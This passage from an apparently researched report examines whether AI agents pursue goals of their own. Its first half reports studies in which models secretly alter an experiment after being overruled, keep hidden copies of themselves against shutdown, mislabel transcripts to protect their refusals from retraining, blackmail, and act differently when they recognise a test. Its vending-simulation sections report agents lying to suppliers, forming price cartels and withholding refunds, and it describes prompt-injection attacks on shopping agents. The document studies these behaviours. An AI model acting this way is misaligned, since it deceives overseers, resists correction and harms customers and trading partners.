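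The behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. The researchers repeatedly revised their prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they closed off the alternatives. For instance, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the rest of the board was unreachable. Models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no such case in real use.

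### Newer models in longer simulations

Anthropic has since reported much better behaviour from its models in the original blackmail tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for new failures in newer models. An AI system played the agent's colleagues and simulated its tools, and the researchers ran each model 20 times in each of the main scenarios.

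In one scenario, a team at an AI laboratory plans to remove introspection-related parts of a model and has overruled the agent's objections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it secretly changed the experiment while presenting it as genuine. Kimi K2.6 made one secret change. The other ten models made none in 200 runs, although most sometimes paused or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of secret changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

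The researchers had written the objections into the scenario, in messages that Gemini had supposedly sent earlier. Gemini may therefore have been continuing the character those messages described, rather than acting out of concern for other models' welfare.

In another simulation, which resembles the bakery's stray copy, an operator told Gemini to shut down. Its instructions said to comply gracefully, but it saved its memory files in a public place and asked readers to copy them. When the operator objected, Gemini removed the visible request and kept a secret copy. This is a single transcript, so it shows that a current model can behave this way but not how often.

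Models were less consistent in a scenario about fraud. The founder of a failing company asks the agent on his laptop to help him hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it refused to help, and sometimes it disobeyed the founder and warned the investors. A model with a stable goal, whether obedience or justice, should have behaved more consistently.

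The best evidence for a preference that overrides instructions comes from a labelling experiment. A model reads a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, and must label the transcript as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label is always "non-compliant". The experiment varies only the description of how developers will use the label.

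| What the prompt states | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" transcripts will train future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" transcripts will serve as the bad examples | 16.7% | 3.3% |

Each percentage comes from 90 attempts. Since the transcripts were the same, the expected effect on future models must explain most of the difference. One model's written reasoning described the arrangement as an attack on the training process.

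With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, and the model mostly refused to label the transcripts, which Anthropic permits. When Lynch and colleagues kept the looser definition but added an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time. Models from other developers made far fewer errors in the basic test, where GPT-5.5's error rate was 11.1%, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

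The result is a goal of sorts, and it persists when the model moves from single answers to longer tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran whole audits as an agent, it mislabelled all ten runs when an honest label would have removed the refusals, and none when the consequence was reversed. The goal is partly human, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, though it didn't endorse this way of protecting that value. If the bakery's owner used such a model to grade other agents' work, the grades could still depend on what she planned to do with them.

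### Role-play, leading scenarios and recognised tests

Language models learn from text that includes plenty of stories about machines scheming to stay switched on, so a model that reads about an affair, a deadline and its own replacement may just be continuing the story. A blackmail email has the same effect either way, but the explanation matters for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. If it is playing a villain, it should stop when the setting changes, whereas a goal of its own should carry over from the email job to the bakery. The labelling test is less open to this criticism because it has little plot and the same models behaved differently when one sentence changed.

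A high rate of misbehaviour in a chosen scenario is also weak evidence about ordinary use. Suppose that one plausible scenario in a thousand makes a model misbehave badly. Researchers who try 3,000 scenarios have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then rerun it and report a rate of 90%. This is useful for finding faults, but the 90% rate doesn't apply to the other 999 scenarios in every thousand. Small changes to a scenario can affect the results too. In one where a company misreports a safety result, models leaked information to outsiders in only 9 of 260 runs, but Claude Opus 4.5 had done so more often in earlier versions with a more active human go-between. Lynch and colleagues accept these limits and want fixed scenarios that don't favour any developer's models.

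Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In the 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and 6.5% of those where it called it a test. Tests may therefore underestimate the danger, although the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever inclined it towards blackmail in some runs may also have inclined it to call them real. In a later, more direct experiment, researchers suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

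Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs at the fictional laboratory, and it secretly changed the experiment in seven of those 12. It also changed the experiment secretly in four of the other eight, so the difference is too small to mean much. A model that suspects a test might behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it thinks the scenario is a game.

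### What Anthropic concludes about its own models

In October 2025, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had only limited misalignment that depended on context, and no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that would drive the model across a wide range of ordinary uses. It rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible".

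In April 2026, Anthropic again found no dangerous coherent goals, in Claude Mythos Preview. But it had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had hidden what they did. This behavior fits an agent trying too hard to complete its assigned task better than one pursuing a goal of its own.

In its August 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, Anthropic says it is "very unlikely" that its tests have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. But it raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the most worrying of these, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets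 were real. In an October filing, the company reported no evidence of goals beyond the assigned tasks in these incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

The August report defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation in a given context, and thezvi quotes this definition with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Under this definition, a model can be misaligned in one conversation and not in the next, without having a lasting goal. Most of the laboratory results fit this picture better than Bostrom's, in which a system has one final goal.

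Anthropic is judging its own products, and outside checks have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review for METR "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the company's report. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

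The company's conclusions also concern the risk of catastrophe, so a finding of no dangerous coherent goals does not rule out small, persistent goals that an economist might care about. An agent that quietly spent £400 a month on servers for itself, for example, would have a non-human goal but might not raise that risk enough to count as dangerous.

### Why a clean result means less for a more capable system

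A test can only rule out a hidden goal if the model can't hide it from the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a model has such a goal, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If they miss a real goal one time in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If a more capable model escapes detection six times in ten, the same clean result lowers it only to about 6%. Anthropic's February conclusion relied partly on its judgment that Opus 4.6 couldn't deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. The company's August report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and that their tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.

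Bad results don't carry over reliably either. Claude models improved on the blackmail tests as they became more capable, so a failure in 2025 wasn't permanent. But developers had seen those tests and could train against the behaviour. Researchers found the labelling failures in later models by testing them in a new way. A system with an unusual goal might reveal it only in a situation nobody had thought to simulate.

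## Experiments in which agents trade and run businesses

A hidden preference like the one in the labelling test would matter to an economy only if agents acted on it when handling money. Several groups have tested how agents behave when given shops, customers and competitors. In almost all of these experiments a person told the agent to make a profit, so the results mainly show what an assigned goal can lead to.

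### Running a real shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

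Claudius lost money. According to Anthropic, mischievous employees goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Giving in to customers this easily is almost the opposite of pursuing a goal against people's wishes. Anthropic also reports that Claudius at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and added an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash to set targets and approve strategy. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half, and the shop began to make money, though its agents also discussed eternal transcendence. Anthropic made both changes in the same phase, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

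That December, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal set up another shop in the newspaper's offices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the shop started with $1,000 and also had a second agent as chief executive. The AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and even with an AI chief executive, the shop ended in financial ruin.

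All of this happened on a very small scale. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, six models, more than 500 customers and a little over $14,000 in total sales. That is about $2,000 per machine before costs, far too little to affect anyone else's prices.

### A simulated year of trading

Simulations let researchers run the same business many times. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco, and has a year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, haggles by email, moves stock into the machine and pays $2 a day for the location. The simulation ends if the agent goes more than ten days in a row without being able to pay. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

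The table combines that leaderboard with newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each balance is an average of five or six solo runs, but some of the conduct occurred in games against other agents.

| Model | Balance after a year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
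| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined price cartels and avoided refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |

Progress has been quick. Grok 4.3, a predecessor of Grok 4.7, finished with $35. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result. This figure is not an actual person's score.

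### Lies to suppliers

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Opus 5.5 met this definition in a calculated way. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price.

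These lies serve an assigned goal, as did the bakery agent's claim that the bakery has thirty shops. The instructions make the final bank balance the only measure of the agent's success, and a soda that costs 35 cents less raises the balance. But the pressure to make money doesn't fully explain the lies, because the model with the highest balance told none. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives a similar comparison for refunds. Over six competitive games, Opus 5 gave customers only $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave them $655 and still came out ahead. At one point Opus 5 decided not to answer refund emails, because this kept money in its account and it saw no obvious punishment. In a real shop, customers could dispute the charge with their bank or stop coming, so ignoring their refund requests might cost more than it saved.

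### Prices above the competitive level

Two sellers can keep prices high without lying to anyone or communicating with each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products. In each of 300 rounds, an agent looked at past prices and profits, read its own notes from earlier rounds and chose a new price. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions made long-run profit the top priority without suggesting that they cooperate.

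The agents still settled on prices above the competitive level with both versions of the prompt. With the first, prices came close to what a monopolist would charge. The second reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales, and prices were lower. Agents with the first prompt wrote more in their notes about avoiding a price war, which helps explain the difference.

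Fear of a price war can be rational. Suppose two cafés each earn £34 a day from coffee at a high price and £22 at the competitive price. If one café undercuts the other, it earns £41 a day until its rival matches the cut.

| | First day | Each day after the rival responds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the high price | £34 | £34 |
| Undercut | £41 | £22 |

A seller that undercuts its rival gains £7 on the first day and then loses £12 a day, so a single day of retaliation wipes out the gain. A seller that looks ahead and expects its rival to respond will keep its price unchanged. This behaviour is hard to address under competition law, which mostly forbids agreements, because the sellers haven't made one.

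In later tests, sellers could message each other directly. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that this increased collusion, though some models were more inclined to collude than others. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of its simulation in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. In this version, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that the model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied having done so.

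Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later made similar proposals, such as splitting up the products or setting minimum prices. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, by TechRepublic's count, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Customers would benefit from some of these broken truces, since they usually lead to lower prices.

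Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times over four Arena games and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs. The earlier model had shown a tendency to collude in every game. Whatever the cause, the change is encouraging for anyone who wants developers to correct such behaviour. But GPT-6 Sol changed for the worse, and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

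### A market with agents on both sides

In Vending-Bench, agents mostly sell to simulated customers who are not agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation from Microsoft, agents act for both customers and businesses (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Agents for 100 customers looked for things such as a restaurant meal or a home repair, and agents for 300 businesses replied with offers. The researchers measured how much each customer valued the purchase, minus the price.

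The best models came close to the highest possible total when the search tool showed them the right businesses. They did worse with more realistic searches. Longer lists of options didn't help much because most agents contacted only a few businesses. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. A fast reply gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as a better offer did.

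A bias like this could change what businesses compete on. If the bakery's agent and every other buyer's agent take the first acceptable offer, a dairy gains more from answering within a second than from making better butter or charging less. Dairies would then spend money on speed that doesn't benefit anyone who eats the butter. Hadfield and Koh worry about shared errors like this.

The Microsoft team also let some businesses cheat, with fake credentials, invented customer numbers and prompt injection. Customers' agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks. Agents running on GPT-4o and some smaller models were also trying to serve their users, but they sent all their payments to businesses that used prompt injection.

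### An economy without business instructions

The experiments so far assign agents the role of buyer or seller, and usually a goal. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tried to avoid this. They put six identical agents, based on GPT or DeepSeek models, in a simulated world for 25 days. The agents could work, vote, send messages and give one another "energy", but had no assigned economic roles or strategy.

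Each agent began with 38 units of energy. Its balance then changed every day as follows:

new energy = old energy − 3 − 0.08 × (calls to the model) + pay for work + gifts received − gifts sent.

An agent whose energy reached zero was permanently eliminated. Agents could gain energy only by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, which yielded 14, 22 and 34 units if an automatic checker accepted the answer. Solving all three would have yielded 70 units, easily enough for six agents that together lost 18 units a day, not counting the energy they used for thinking.

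In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents that couldn't have paid the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. Agents also made loans and traded promises of work for votes. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for support in an election. After winning, it gave all three puzzles to other agents, and it later admitted that it had broken its promise.

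These economies were not very productive. The agents solved 62 of the 900 puzzles and earned 944 units of energy, but they used about 1,468 units on the 18,349 model calls they made to think and talk. The average agent lasted about 11 days, whereas an agent that did nothing could have lasted 12 on its starting energy. The transfers were also small, at about 1.6 units each, or half a day's charge.

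Zhang and Shang also ran a world without puzzles. Its agents sent 83 messages and an elected leader chose supplies for the group, but nobody transferred any energy. The researchers conclude that messages, balances and a way to pay are not enough to start an economy without productive work. They may be right, but the evidence is thin, because there was only one such world and two of the 12 worlds with puzzles had no transfers either. A separate limit on model calls also removed this world's agents while they still had energy, so a gift of energy would not have saved anyone.

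The main comparison concerned power. In half of the 12 worlds, the winner of an election decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the winner had a title but the system handed out puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality with Gini coefficients, which are 0 when everyone has the same amount and approach 1 when one agent has everything. Their score for a world was

*D* = the average over all days of ½ × (Gini of puzzles assigned so far + Gini of energy).

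Real control over the puzzles raised *D* by 0.085 on average (0.122 with GPT and 0.047 with DeepSeek). Only 10 of the 400 possible ways of relabelling the worlds give a difference that large. Most of the increase came from energy rather than from access to puzzles. Elected agents with real control made the group less equal by giving themselves more of the work, but they also made it better organised by leaving fewer days without any work assigned.

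### Where the need for energy came from

Zhang and Shang designed the agents to need energy: each lost 3 units a day and stopped when its balance reached zero. The standard instructions also assigned the agents a goal by telling them to survive. The need for energy alone is not a goal, because an agent could let its balance run out.

The researchers therefore removed that sentence in four worlds and compared them with four matching worlds that kept it. Rescue transfers hardly changed, going from 12 to 14. All 24 agents died in the worlds without the sentence, so their deaths don't show whether they tried less hard to stay alive. Loans fell from 12 to 1, but they fell just as far when the researchers kept the sentence and only replaced political words with neutral symbols, so the matching worlds probably had unusually many loans.

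In another four worlds, agents could still see and transfer energy, but running out had no effect.

| Across four worlds | Energy keeps agents running | Energy has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 41 | 1 |
| Rescues | 12 | 0 |
| Promises of work | 9 | 36 |

When agents could no longer die, they stopped sending energy because nobody needed it, but they kept competing for puzzles. An agent that cared only about survival would have had no reason to compete. The most likely explanation is that developers train these models to complete tasks, and the researchers gave them tasks. If so, energy was an instrumental goal in the ordinary worlds, and the puzzles were closer to a final goal. Pure self-preservation also does not explain the rescues well, since an agent that sends energy shortens its own life.

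GPT and DeepSeek behaved too differently for one general description of "AI agents" to fit both. Nearly all of the fall in transfers came from two GPT worlds, and all of the increase in promises came from two DeepSeek worlds.

Agents can start to work, share and bargain without being told to do business, as long as someone builds a world where these actions are possible and useful. This supports part of the argument about instrumental convergence, but it is weak evidence for non-human goals because the researchers supplied the tasks, the scarcity and, in most worlds, the instruction to survive. A better test would be to give agents plenty of energy and no tasks, and check whether they still gather more.

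### Market effects that don't need a non-human goal

Sellers in these experiments kept prices high, lied to suppliers and formed cartels because someone had asked them to make a profit. Buyers' agents rewarded speed over quality while trying to serve their users. Obedient agents will therefore probably bring some collusion, manipulation and waste into markets before AI systems have goals of their own. Even widespread cartels among AI sellers would be poor evidence that the sellers had acquired such goals.

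The experiments provide much less evidence about whether non-human goals would make these problems worse. None of them compared an agent that had such a goal with an equally capable one that didn't. Such a goal would also be hard to detect in an agent whose job is to make a profit. If the bakery's agent saved every spare pound, its owner might become suspicious, but in Vending-Bench the agent is instructed to build up a large balance. An agent that wanted money for itself would look the same until the year ended and somebody tried to collect the money.

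Researchers could test whether the source of an agent's goal affects its behavior. They could train one copy of a model to value rented servers, give an otherwise identical copy an ordinary instruction to rent them, and put both in the same market. Then they could withdraw the instruction, fine both agents and offer them the chance to move their money. If the two copies behaved alike until researchers withdrew the instruction, the source of the goal would matter mainly when people tried to correct an agent, and much less for the prices it paid.

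Short simulations also leave out most of what restrains a dishonest business. Vending-Bench agents don't face lawsuits, and a year is not long enough for a bad reputation to drive them out of a trade. Real customers can switch to another shop, and new competitors can enter when prices are high. These forces might break up a cartel that looks stable over 300 rounds. But longer periods would also give agents more time to learn how to sustain a cartel. A small number of runs can also miss rare but serious behaviour. If a model does something terrible in one run out of a hundred, there is a 94% chance that it won't appear in six runs.

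Agents increasingly recognise the simulations, too. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' account of how Claude Fable 5.2 ran its vending machine that November. The model recognised that it was in a test and recalled details from the research paper about the test, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th.

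Fable 5.2 may have run its simulated shop worse because it correctly suspected that it was in a simulation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model that traded timidly in the simulation could trade more boldly in a real shop, or it could remain suspicious there and treat an honest supplier's bankruptcy as a trick.

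## What traffic and payment data show about agents now

Web server logs and public blockchains partly show how much agents already do in the real economy, which simulations can't show. The logs record the requests each server receives, and the blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read, list every payment made on them. These records show what software did and how often, but not whose goal it was pursuing.

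### How much web traffic is automated

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*). Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said this was the first time bots had overtaken people. But the technology group Thales had already put bots at 51% of web traffic in 2024 and 53% in 2025 (Williams, 2026, *Bots make up 53% of web traffic, Thales report says*). Fastly, which also carries traffic for websites, counted only 29% in the third quarter of 2025 (The Manila Times, 2026, *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says*).

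These companies count different things. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging agents to use websites, points out that Cloudflare's figure covers only requests for pages, while Thales's also covers API calls, in which one program requests data from another. What is counted can greatly change bots' share of traffic. Suppose a person opens a shop's page, and the browser makes one request for the page and 60 more for its images and scripts. A crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, makes only one request for the same page because it needs only the text. Bots then make half of the page requests but less than 2% of all requests.

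Each company also sees only its own customers' traffic. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, so Cloudflare's sample is large but not random. Detection systems sometimes mistake people for bots, and they miss many AI-controlled browsers that behave like people. All three companies sell services for managing or blocking bots, so they benefit when customers worry about bots. Their figures may still be accurate, but outsiders have no complete record to check them against.

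### Separating agents from other bots

Bot traffic comes from ordinary search engines, programs that check whether a site is working, and fraudsters' scripts, as well as from AI agents. Headlines often attribute all of it to agents, as in Wheatley's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026). Weiss and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, likewise call the non-human majority "agent traffic".

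Even figures for "AI agents" can consist mostly of crawlers. DataDome, which sells bot protection, recorded nearly 25 billion AI agent requests in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*. Two Meta crawlers made 49.7% of them. One mainly collects text for training models, and the other indexes pages so that Meta's AI can answer questions.

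Agentic browsers, which can click links and fill in forms for a user, made far fewer requests. DataDome counted 12.5 million in August and 58.2 million in September. Meta's personal agent, Muse, became fully available on 22 September and made a third of September's requests. Without Muse, the total still more than tripled. But September's total was only about 0.7% of the AI requests DataDome recorded in an average month that quarter.

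| Traffic | Examples | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| All bots | Search engines, site monitors, fraud scripts, AI crawlers and agents | 57.5% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, June 2026 |
| AI crawlers | Meta's and OpenAI's crawlers | 12.4 billion requests from Meta's two crawlers on DataDome's network, third quarter of 2026 |
| Agents acting for a user | ChatGPT's browser, Comet, Muse | 58.2 million requests on DataDome's network, September 2026 |
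| Agents acting for nobody | The stray copy of the bakery's agent | None |

The figure for agents acting for users is probably too low. It leaves out agents that DataDome failed to detect, and programs such as ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, classifies such programs as assistant crawlers, separate from agents that carry out whole tasks.

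Growth rates can also mislead when the starting point is small. HUMAN Security, another security company, reported that traffic from agents that take actions on websites grew by 7,851% in a year. These agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*.

We can't tell from the number of bots how many agents are acting on no one's behalf. A server log records a visitor's network address, the name it gives and the time of each request, and a stray copy of an agent could look ordinary in all three. It would run on rented servers, but so does Muse. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and similar infrastructure. Muse's requests follow a daily pattern consistent with human use, which suggests that people are behind them. The lack of such a pattern would prove little, since a bakery might have its agent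 check prices every hour of the night. Hosting companies could produce a better estimate by choosing accounts at random and trying to trace each one to a person who still wants its software to run.

### The forecast of a thousand times human traffic

Prince has predicted that automated traffic will reach a thousand times human traffic, and has said this could happen within five years, according to Observer. Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, made a similar forecast to investors in August 2026, assuming current trends continue. He added that his predictions had been wrong before, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026).

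Bots make 57.5% of requests and humans make 42.5%, or about 1.35 bot requests for every human one. If human traffic stays constant, bot traffic must grow about 739-fold to reach a thousand bot requests per human request. That is about nine and a half doublings, so reaching it in five years would require bot traffic to double every 6.3 months.

AI traffic has recently grown about that fast. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) counted 12.2 billion AI requests in the first quarter of 2026 and 17.7 billion in the second. The total reached nearly 25 billion in the third quarter, doubling in about six months. But automated traffic as a whole has grown much more slowly. It rose by about 23% in 2025, while human traffic rose by about 3%, according to HUMAN Security. At those rates, the ratio of automated to human traffic would take about 37 years to reach a thousand.

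The two growth rates are compatible if AI still makes up a small share of automated traffic. If that share is a tenth, and AI traffic doubles every six months while all other traffic stays constant, automated traffic would reach about 140 times human traffic after five years and 1,000 times about a year and a half later. The forecast depends mainly on whether AI traffic can keep doubling for that long, which nine months of data from one company can't establish.

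Prince explains the growth by saying that a person shopping for a camera might look at five shops, while an agent might look at 5,000. He also expects agents to make small payments for access, which could slow the growth he predicts. If each shop charged a tenth of a cent per page, reading one page at each of 5,000 shops would cost $5, and most buyers would tell the agent to look at fewer shops.

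Even if the forecast came true, machines wouldn't necessarily make up most of the economy. The agent makes a thousand times as many requests as the shopper would have, but it still buys one camera for one person.

### What automated readers have done to publishers

Websites let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them visitors, who saw advertisements or bought things. AI systems often answer questions without sending the reader to a website. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 showing that Google's search crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. The ratio was about 1,700 to one for OpenAI and about 73,000 to one for Anthropic.

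These ratios can change quickly. Anthropic's fell below 2,000 in July 2026, *terms.txt* reports, while the company was dividing its crawling among programs with separate purposes. Part of the fall may therefore come from how Cloudflare counts those programs. AI companies also differ in how many visitors they send to websites. In the second quarter of 2026, ChatGPT-User fetched 6% fewer pages than in the first quarter, while ChatGPT sent websites 17% more visitors. Meta's two crawlers made 9.1 billion requests and sent almost no visitors, according to DataDome.

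Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of website. The figure doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused. Some publishers blame AI summaries for lost visits, and people who don't visit a site don't see its advertisements, as Ma and Wong explain in *Bots outnumber humans online*.

Bots can also cost a site more to serve than people do. Networks keep copies of popular pages close to readers, but crawlers also request obscure pages that only the main servers hold. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that bots made about 35% of its page views but over 65% of its most expensive requests, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026).

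Site owners have long used a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages not to visit, but compliance is voluntary, and AI search crawlers rarely check the file. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new sites. Owners have less choice about Google, which uses the same crawler for search and AI. A site that blocked it would also disappear from Google's search results, and Google supplies about 88% of the visitors that sites receive from referrals.

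Cloudflare launched a system in July 2025 that lets sites charge crawlers for access. A year later, Weiss and colleagues reported more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but gave no figure for what sites earn by charging per crawl. They think licensing is unlikely to fully replace publishers' lost income.

Companies with assigned purposes caused all these changes, and most of them can be identified and held accountable. An agent without an owner would have no reputation to protect, so a rule that relies on honest identification would restrain it less. Impersonation is already common. DataDome reported 16.4 million requests from software falsely claiming to be one of Meta's crawlers. But sites that charge for access might welcome an ownerless agent that sites dependent on advertising would block, because it would pay them just as the stray copy pays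 its server company.

### How agents pay

Card networks are adapting their existing systems so that an agent can pay on behalf of a person or business. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a digital token and checks that the buyer authorised the agent. It also lets the shop and the bank know that an agent is involved. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops tell approved agents from malicious bots.

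Card networks have published few figures on agent spending. In December 2025, Visa reported "hundreds" of agent purchases in controlled trials, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. Mastercard's chief executive told investors after the third quarter of 2026 that the numbers were growing every week but were not yet significant overall, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

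Unreliability may be one reason for the slow start. Visa gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks, in which they had to find out what a customer needed and buy nothing if no product fitted. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and about half of the failed runs ended in a purchase. In a Visa survey, 23% of American consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them.

Cards are also too expensive for very small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) notes that Stripe, a payment company, normally charges American online merchants 2.9% plus 30 cents. A one-cent sale would therefore cost the seller more than 30 cents in fees. The x402 system avoids these fees by using stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. A program requests something from a server, such as a search result, and the server replies with a price. The program sends back a signed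 payment authorisation. A third party called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and pays the network's fee.

The signature proves only that the payer controls a particular wallet, the software account that holds the tokens. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists as one attraction of such systems that they don't assume a human owner, as conventional finance does, but also warns that these systems could make some agents impossible to stop. The bakery's stray copy would have trouble getting its own card, but it could use x402 as soon as it controlled a funded wallet.

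### How much agents spend through x402

Everyone can see x402 payments on the blockchain, yet estimates of their value differ enormously.

| Source | What it covers | Headline total | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* | One 30-day period | $24 million in press reports; about $3 million on blockchains | $1.6 million |
| Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* | The blockchain Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | Between $188,000 and $20.3 million |
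| Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?* | Three blockchains, since May 2025 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) | All payments of the same technical type on five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million |

Bitquery's total is so large because other businesses use the same type of payment. Almost 90% of the money went through a single contract that moves tokens between blockchains, and the remaining $317 million still includes trading and ordinary shopping.

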